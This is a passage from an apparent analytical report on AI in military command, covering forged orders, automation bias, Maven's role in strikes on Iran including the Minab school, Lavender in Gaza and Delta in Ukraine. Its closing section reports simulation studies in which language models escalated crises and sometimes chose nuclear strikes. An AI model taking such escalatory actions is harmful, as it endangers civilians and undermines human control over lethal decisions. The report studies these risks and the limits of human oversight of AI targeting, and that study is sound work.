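Both headquarters in that example were honest. A captured or faulty computer may send different information to different units. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this as the problem of Byzantine generals, who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them may be traitors. All the loyal generals have to make the same decision, and if their commander is loyal, they have to follow his order. With unsigned messages, tolerating f traitors takes at least

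n = 3f + 1

generals. One traitor therefore requires four generals, and two require seven.

Three are too few, as an example with a commander and two lieutenants, A and B, shows. The commander tells A to attack, but B says the commander told him to retreat. If B is lying, the commander is loyal and A must obey him by attacking. If the commander sent two different orders, A needs to do the same as B. A can't distinguish the two cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat if the commander told him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

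With three lieutenants, each can tell the other two which order he received and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies about an order to attack, each loyal lieutenant still counts two votes for attacking and one for retreating. If the commander is the traitor and tells two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat, all three count the same votes and attack together.

If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, B can no longer invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, A and B can compare them, see that the commander is the traitor and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as staying put. With signatures, three generals are enough to cope with one traitor, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

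This works if every message arrives within a known time, which a jammer can prevent. Systems that must tolerate delays of unknown length need 3f + 1 computers, even when they sign their messages.

Computers need to vote when several of them hold copies of the same data or program and have to act as a single system. Ordinary orders don't need a vote, because a battery obeys its battalion.

### Copies of a software commander

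One proposed design for robot forces depends on such copies. Every vehicle would carry the same command program, and three to five of the copies would broadcast orders many times a second. Given the same information, the copies would always produce the same orders, and the other vehicles would follow the majority. Unlike the loss of a human headquarters, the loss of one broadcasting vehicle would not interrupt command.

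Critics reply that the copies would not have the same information for long. If only half of them receive a report, the two halves issue different orders, and the majority a vehicle sees depends on which copies it can hear. Even wired computers in peacetime have had this trouble, as when a single failed diode once made the Space Shuttle's redundant computers disagree. Constant broadcasts would also give away the vehicles' positions, and an enemy who captured one vehicle could search the program they all run for weaknesses. A flaw in that program could disable the whole force at once, whereas human commanders tend to make different mistakes.

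Supporters answer that a copy can miss a few updates without harm, because the next message brings it up to date. When two groups of vehicles reconnect, the software can merge their pictures of the battlefield or treat one group's as correct. A vehicle that loses contact still has its last orders and can fight on alone or in a small group. Engineers can correct a flaw after a battle. Supporters accept that making this reliable would take years of testing.

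Redundant copies protect against the loss of a vehicle but much less well against bad links, because merging the pictures later can't undo a move already made. The fallback, in which each vehicle continues with its last orders, resembles mission command. It works only if those orders include enough of the purpose for a program to adapt when the situation changes. While a vehicle is out of contact, no one can intervene in what it does, whatever level of delegation its commander chose.

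### Stolen credentials and forged orders

A digital signature proves that a message's sender had the right key, but the sender may not be the key's owner. If an enemy captures an unlocked tablet or steals an officer's login, the network may treat his messages as genuine. He could then order a unit to move, or report false positions that lead real commanders to give the wrong orders.

The damage a user can do depends on their permissions. In September 2025 an Army technology official warned in a memo that any authorised user of the NGC2 prototype could reach all its data and applications, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The official rated the system "very high risk", BNN Bloomberg reports. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, Palantir said the reviewers had found no vulnerabilities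 in its platform, and the Army's chief information officer said the review had helped reduce the problems.

By July 2026, according to Axios, the Army was scanning every application before allowing it onto the network. During recent testing, the network had automatically isolated one that behaved strangely. The Army had also asked its suppliers to let soldiers log in just once, because soldiers using an earlier version had to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. A single login makes the tablet usable in a fight, but if someone else picks the tablet up, security depends more on checks that run in the background.

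Older practices also help against forged orders. A number and a time on each order let a unit reject an old one that an enemy has recorded and resent. A unit that receives a surprising order can confirm it by another route, such as a voice call to someone its members know, though this takes minutes and reduces the time saved by a faster network.

Headquarters can cancel a stolen credential once it discovers the theft. But a unit whose link is jammed may not receive the cancellation and may keep accepting forged orders until the credential expires. Shorter expiry times reduce this danger, but they also lock out loyal soldiers who lose contact for too long.

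## What is left for commanders to decide?

Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that armies have many layers of command mainly because one person can direct only a few others. Nobody could give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one. Most team sports, he notes, field between five and a dozen players a side, and football with 100 players a side and 50 balls would have to be organised completely differently. If software can keep track of far more units than a person can, some layers of command may become unnecessary.

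The number of subordinates a leader directs is called the span of control. If every leader directs five, 10,000 soldiers need 2,000 leaders, who need 400 above them, then 80, 16, 4 and finally one commander. That makes six layers and about 2,500 leaders. If every leader can direct fifty, they need 200 leaders, then 4, then one, which makes three layers and 205 leaders. An order then passes through half as many headquarters, each of which might delay or misread it.

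A commander with more direct subordinates has less attention for each. An hour divided equally among five people gives each of them 12 minutes, but divided among fifty it gives each 72 seconds. Software could make up the difference if the commander used most of the 12 minutes to ask where a unit was and how much fuel it had, but it would help less if he and the subordinate spent the time arguing over whether the attack was a good idea.

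Leaders also train their soldiers, keep discipline and take over when a superior dies. Drones need none of this from a leader, so spans of control will probably widen first in units made up of drones. Scharre expects swarms to emerge over several decades, and he compares the people in charge of them to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but can't intervene in real time.

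### Who gains power when everyone sees the same map?

So far, the evidence shows that AI has reduced the size of staffs more than the number of layers of command. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software made each step faster, but requests to strike still went through the chain of command for approval.

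A shared map could also encourage senior officers to interfere in small actions, because a general can now see a company's position as easily as its captain can. Sometimes the general should step in, for instance if the captain is about to destroy a bridge that only the general knows a brigade will need.

Senior commanders who routinely make their subordinates' decisions risk the failures that Martin van Creveld saw when Washington chose individual targets in Vietnam. A general who follows one company on a screen neglects the others, and a captain who expects to be overruled may wait for instructions. A better display could make these problems worse, because a detailed map looks complete even where the sensors have missed something.

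The same data could instead let small units do work that used to require a division's staff. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Units that can decide for themselves can also keep fighting when jamming cuts them off. However, higher headquarters exist partly to prevent the mistakes that units can make when they act alone. For example, two batteries may waste shells on the same target, and they may not know that a friendly patrol has just entered the area.

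The technology allows all of these arrangements. Maven can limit what each user sees according to role and clearance, so someone has to decide what a captain may see and do without asking. An army might let batteries handle routine fire missions while its most senior officers take over politically sensitive strikes, which would leave the headquarters in between with the least to decide.

### What can a person check in 72 seconds?

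"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. How much control that gives them depends on how many decisions each person has to make.

If 20 people share 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation gets

20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. This is an illustration that combines two separately reported figures. The corps' 20-person cell is not known to have handled 1,000 recommendations an hour, and the rate of 1,000 was a hope for firing units. The sum also assumes that all 20 people do nothing but review. If half of them have other work, or if two people must check each recommendation, the time falls to 36 seconds.

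In 72 seconds, a trained officer can check whether the box on the image surrounds something that looks like a launcher, when the image was taken, whether the map shows friendly troops nearby, and whether the target is on the no-strike list. He can't watch an hour of video to see whether families use the building, telephone the unit that made the report, or find out whether three sightings came from the same drone. He is also unlikely to discover that the no-strike list is out of date. He therefore has to trust the people and systems that supplied the information on his screen.

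Sorting the recommendations first would help. If reviewers could dismiss 900 of the 1,000 in 20 seconds each, they would have nine minutes for each of the remaining 100. But this only works if they can recognise the difficult cases in 20 seconds, and some of the most dangerous errors occur in cases that look routine, such as a clear photograph of a truck that belongs to an aid agency.

More time may not be enough either. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful when operators approve decisions by a neural network whose reasoning they can't understand. An officer doesn't need to understand the network to check its label for a target against a photograph. The objection is stronger when the software ranks a thousand targets by importance, because the officer can't check a ranking that way.

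### How often do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

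People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The 20, 25 and 16 per cent figures therefore measure how much people relied on AI, and only partly how often it misled them.

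Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

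The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. It seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison uses 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 rounds with AI advice expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only changed answers.

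A real headquarters may also do worse than the cadets, who had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer in a hurry may see the software's label first. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation. Someone who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Better software may therefore make fewer errors, but reviewers may find each one harder to catch.

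### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. According to Breaking Defense, the shootdowns accounted for two of only 11 Patriot launches.

Patriot crews had to pick out a few missiles among many aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. Suppose the system had recognised all nine attacks but mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms, so only nine of its 50 alarms would have been real. The same arithmetic applies to finding rare missile launchers among many trucks.

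In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace much of the problem to the Army. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews confidence in it. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, in which the software was supposed only to propose attacks for approval, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

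The US Navy gave people a larger role with Aegis, a similar system on its ships. Several sailors help to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that distinguishes friend from enemy might be faulty. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a descending military one. The crew would have spared the airliner if they had trusted Aegis more, although less trust in the machine might have saved the Tornado and the F-18.

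### Do training, warnings and second checks work?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision making helped the cadets, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. They took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. The gap between the two groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. But background in AI had no detectable effect of its own, so lessons about AI are less likely to explain the result.

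Warnings work only if people can use them. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had extensive training and testing as when told that its testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the civilians. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that a supplier with a poor product could also make. Showing uncertainty will therefore help only if someone independent has checked the figures.

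Alerts are also easy to ignore. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent warnings for drivers who relied too much on its driver-assistance software. By April 2024 American regulators had opened an investigation that covered the update. Explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or too hard to follow, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. The designs that worked best made users check the output for themselves.

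A second opinion may add less than it seems to. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own information, which is the same double-counting error that occurs in intelligence fusion. Contextual information that the AI lacked did improve their performance. Similarly, a military reviewer may find a call from a patrol near the target more useful than another score from the same images.

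People also need practice at working without the software. Automation has made flying safer, but it has given pilots fewer chances to take control in difficult conditions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita raise this concern in discussing Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. Staff officers who have never written a plan from scratch may likewise struggle to spot what is missing from a machine's draft.

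None of these remedies is supported by strong evidence from a working headquarters. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army added safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, but a Patriot battery still shot down the F-18. A headquarters could at least test whether human approval stops errors by slipping known ones into its reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgement

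The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay reasons that current AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as what a blurred shape is or which word comes next. When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises demand for butter. Prediction needs data and judgement about what to do with the result, so both become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. A weather forecast can give a 60 per cent chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

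The same applies to the suspected missile launcher that two independent sensors have flagged, with a 77 per cent chance of being real. Let B be the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of destroying an innocent vehicle by mistake. If p is the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, a strike does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the commander thinks the mistake would be three times as bad as the success would be good, the threshold is 75 per cent and he should strike. If he thinks it would be four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent and he should wait. Software can calculate the threshold, but someone has to judge how bad the mistake would be relative to the success. A company that builds a fixed threshold into its product has already made that judgement for the commander, perhaps without telling him.

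Lindsay also argues that automation works where institutions have already made a task orderly. He lists eight conditions that favour machine learning, including clear inputs and outputs, plentiful data, measurable goals and a task that changes slowly. Supply, personnel and medical administration meet them fairly often, because armies have given this work standard forms and procedures. Combat seldom meets them, and an enemy also has a reason to corrupt the data or move the fight to places and targets that the software's training did not cover.

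On this view, using more AI makes an army depend more on people, who have to find data, repair faults and settle disputes between offices. This fits Maven's development, in which soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 doesn't count their engineers.

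Newer models weaken Lindsay's argument about orderly tasks, which dates from when ChatGPT was new. Language models can now read orders, chat messages and badly formatted reports that someone once had to convert for older software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say a decision-support system should take in such unstructured information. But units still have to share their spreadsheets before a model can read them. On mission analysis, where much of the work is deciding what matters, even the best model tested missed many of the experts' requirements.

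A more serious challenge to the distinction is that a model could learn to predict a commander's judgement from his past decisions. It might do this well for routine choices, such as which of two similar trucks to strike first. But rare decisions leave few examples to learn from, and the commander may not know his own view until he has talked it through. Even if the argument is right that judgement becomes more valuable, an army could still give its officers only 72 seconds to use it.

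### Who is responsible for a wrong recommendation?

Under US Army doctrine, commanders remain responsible for what they delegate, and advice from a program doesn't change that. But punishing the commander won't prevent another mistake if the commander wasn't the cause.

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a fuel tanker that the software labelled a launcher. If the image clearly showed a tanker and he had time to look, he is largely to blame. If senior people instructed him to trust the label more than its accuracy justified, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the error to them. An officer who has to approve fifty targets an hour is in a similar position, because someone above him chose the pace.

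The cause may also predate the operation by years. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would leave the system on for so long. Ding blames a disconnect between Army users and the software contractors. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is in service. It recommends certification before the military awards a contract, so that officials can examine the design choices.

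Spreading responsibility this widely gives each party less reason to be careful if the officer can blame the software, the company can blame the data, and the data's owner can blame an old procedure. One answer is to keep the commander responsible for the strike and also hold others responsible for specific failures, such as a company not reporting a known fault.

Judging an officer's decision after a wrong strike requires a record of what the software recommended, what the officer could see and how long he had to decide. Without such a log, which the early NGC2 prototype lacked, investigators could not tell whether he had ignored a clear warning or never received one.

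## What does use in war show so far?

Armed forces have used command software in several wars, but they publish far more about its speed than about its mistakes. The table compares the cases with the most public evidence.

| Case | What the software did | Level of delegation | Reported gain | Reported errors | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exercises from 2020 (Maven) | Found and ranked targets, passed on fire orders | Drafts for approval | About 20 people matched a cell with 2,000 staff | In tests, it recognised about 60 per cent of objects correctly | Soldiers, officials and contractors |
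| Iran, 2026 (Maven) | Ranked targets, matched weapons, drafted strike plans | Drafts for approval | 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours | A strike on a school; the software's part is in dispute | US commanders, anonymous officials, UN experts |
| Gaza, from 2023 (Gospel and Lavender) | Proposed buildings and people as targets | Drafts for approval | 100 new targets a day, against 50 a year before | About 10 per cent of the people it marked | Israeli officers, most of them anonymous; the army disputes much of it |
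| Ukraine (Delta) | Showed many units the same map | Advises | Faster sharing of sightings | Attempts to steal users' data; no public error rate | Ukrainian officials and outside researchers |

### Twenty people against 2,000

Probasco is the source of the best-known figure about Maven, that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a 2003 targeting cell with 2,000. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The 2003 cell handled "time-critical" targets, which might soon move, and "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

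The corps matched that cell in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a war in which the enemy hid and civilians lived nearby. The two numbers may also cover different jobs, because one counts the people in a cell and the other may include everyone who supported it. Some of the saving may not come from AI. Before Maven, the Army's artillery staffs had no easy access to satellite images, and a better data link alone would have saved them time.

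Later versions of the claim left out some of this context. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote in 2026 that 20 soldiers had "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel", though they mention that the first test, in August 2020, went rather poorly. A Palantir architect quoted by Sandboxx called the 2,000 staff "intelligence officers".

None of these versions includes a count of wrongly chosen targets. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting.

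Figures on accuracy are less favourable. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Pentagon data shows that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. A Spanish version of the article, UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, gives 84 per cent for human analysts. Bloomberg published the same two percentages in 2024, so they describe older models. They also measure the software and the analysts separately, and an analyst who corrects the software's labels might do better than either.

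The exercises are good evidence that a small team using Maven can move targets through the approval process at a pace that once required a much larger staff. They don't show how many of those targets would have been the right ones in a war.

### Iran: 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March.

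On 11 March Admiral Cooper of Central Command put the total at over 5,500. In a video statement described in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he credited AI tools with turning work that used to take hours or days into seconds. He did not name the tools.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave more detail at a Palantir conference the next day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven had combined data on enemy positions, picked the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. By Cooper's account, people made every final decision.

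Press accounts disagree about the role of Claude, the language model inside Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that it doesn't create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Claude's maker, Anthropic, was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but nobody had to choose each target that quickly, because several teams can work at once and American officials had been developing targets in Iran for years. They added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. After the first day the pace fell to a little over 400 targets a day. The first day's total therefore depended on old target lists and the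 number of missiles and aircraft in the region, as well as on software. The Pentagon has not published an estimate of what the same staff could have done without Maven.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 168.

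The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website, but American databases still listed the site as military. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

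In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and whether a human had checked it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation continued. Officials said in the autumn that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterms. By late November the Pentagon had still not publicly explained the strike.

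The public therefore knows the findings only through leaks, which differ. In March, former officials told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

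Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. According to Hindustan Times' summary of that report, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The order for an overwhelming first assault had also shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

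CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or if they showed only the age of a record and not the contradictions in it. Staff who received no warning need better software, but staff who dismissed one need more time and a commander who will accept a shorter target list.

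In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. According to the mission, US forces had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and they recklessly failed to verify it. An old database entry would not explain why anyone expected a commander there, so the account is still incomplete. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the base going astray, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. The US State Department rejected the report.

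No public evidence shows that software chose the school on its own. People have made the same kind of mistake without such software, as NATO's planners did with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven contributed to the strike at Minab because people relied on it for a check it was not doing. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. Such tools might have helped to prevent the strike if they had been in use beforehand.

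### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used two systems to propose targets in Gaza, the Gospel for buildings and other structures and Lavender for people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said later that year that a machine had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where intelligence staff used to find 50 a year. Press reports took him to mean the Gospel.

The main claims about Lavender come from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him, anonymously, that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

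According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The officers said the mistakes included people who had the same name as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Confirming that a target is male would catch almost none of these mistakes. The 90 per cent figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as members of Hamas, which runs a civil administration as well as an armed wing.

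The army denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on known members of armed groups, and said analysts must examine each target independently. No outsider has inspected the system or the sample, so readers have to weigh anonymous but detailed testimony against an official denial. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require an independent examination and still give an officer only 20 seconds to do it.

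Even if every detail of the investigation is right, the software does not account for all the harm. The officers also said that commanders accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant, which the army disputes. Under such a rule, even an accurate target list would have led to many civilian deaths. A longer list leads to more deaths because the rule then applies to thousands more strikes.

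### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta system began as a volunteer project and spread through the armed forces. It shows enemy positions on a shared map that soldiers can open on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones. The sightings come from drone crews, reconnaissance units, satellites and other sources. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (Kateryna Bondar, 2024) compares Delta with the American effort to connect the country's military services and allies.

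Delta speeds up the sharing of sightings between units, while Maven speeds up the ranking of targets. Suppose a drone crew marks a gun behind a village on Delta's map. A mortar team from another unit can see the mark within moments and tell its commander, without waiting for the report to go up to a division and back down. People still decide who fires, using the map as a guide. Sharing sightings this way suits a front where many small units each see a little of the enemy.

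Wide access also gives attackers more ways in and spreads mistakes, since a wrong mark reaches every unit that opens the map. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had used a hijacked defence ministry account to send Delta users messages meant to trick them into installing data-stealing software.

Delta's effect is hard to separate from that of the drones that feed it, since both spread through the army during the same years. A shared map also does not solve the problem of recognising targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

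### Russia and China

Outsiders know much less about Russian and Chinese systems. No independent figures show how quickly or how accurately Russia's Svod works in battle.

Evidence on the overall speed of Russian strikes is mixed. Sandboxx reports that Russian forces often took days to find and strike a target in Ukraine, though they have since improved. But according to General Ellis, they struck radio transmitters almost instantly. Transmitters are presumably quicker to find than other targets. Neither account shows how much software contributed.

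*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the Chinese military's purchasing documents, one of the main public sources on China's experiments. The documents show what the military wants, and perhaps what it lacks, but not whether suppliers delivered the products or whether they work. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no battlefield record to check either.

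### Why more targets can mean a worse result

The Pentagon reported on the war with Iran mostly in numbers, including 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's summary of a November 2026 article in The Atlantic. Such a total counts a strike the same whether it destroyed a missile launcher, an empty shed or a school.

A staff that works down a ranked list reaches less valuable targets as it speeds up, while the harm of hitting the wrong building stays the same. Suppose the first 100 targets are worth 10 points each and the next 900 are worth 1 point each. A mistaken strike gains nothing and costs 40 points. If 2 per cent of strikes are mistaken, each of the later 900 targets brings on average

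0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.18 points

which is barely worth the missile. If haste raises the error rate to 3 per cent, the average becomes

0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 40 = −0.23 points

and the 900 extra strikes do more harm than good, although they make up 90 per cent of the total.

Missile supplies are also limited. Defense One reports that Stanley said in September the war had shown that the Pentagon needs to plan operations using a 90-day picture of its munitions. When software finds targets faster than factories can replace missiles, it becomes more important to leave some targets alone.

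What the enemy can still do is a more useful measure than the number of strikes. On 10 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent since the war began and its ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. These falls are evidence that the campaign had an effect, though Iran may also have been saving its remaining missiles. By November, according to 72news.ru, President Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes. Neither fact shows what would have happened if a slower staff had worked from a shorter target list.

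To judge the software, investigators would need to know which targets it proposed and which came from people, how old the intelligence was, how long each review took and how many proposals reviewers rejected. They would also have to check a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about, and record what was really there and who died.

Finding out whether the software makes mistakes more or less common would take a large sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of strikes are mistaken when people work without the software and 0.5 per cent when they use it. Investigators would have to check about 4,700 strikes made with the software and 4,700 made without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also have to compare similar targets, because staff may use the software for the easier ones. One terrible strike can't settle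 the question, and neither can a thousand strikes without known errors if nobody has looked for them. The campaign against Iran was large enough for such a study, provided that the Pentagon kept the records and carried out enough of its strikes without the software.

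## Could machine advice or machine speed start or widen a war?

The strike on the school at Minab happened in a war that leaders had already chosen. Software could also help start or widen a war in three ways. It could give leaders bad advice, so that they attack when they might have waited. Two automated forces could react to each other's moves before anyone can call them off. Or events could move so fast that leaders have no time to consult allies, check a warning or show an opponent that they are holding back. Researchers have tested machine advice in simulations, while the evidence on speed comes mostly from accidents and false alarms.

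### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which eight copies of one language model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote out its reasoning and picked from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

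All five models escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Nuclear strikes were rare. In the peaceful scenario, they made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. A raw version of GPT-4, without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose them 7 per cent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

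*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in an invented US-China crisis with no nuclear options. It found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario.

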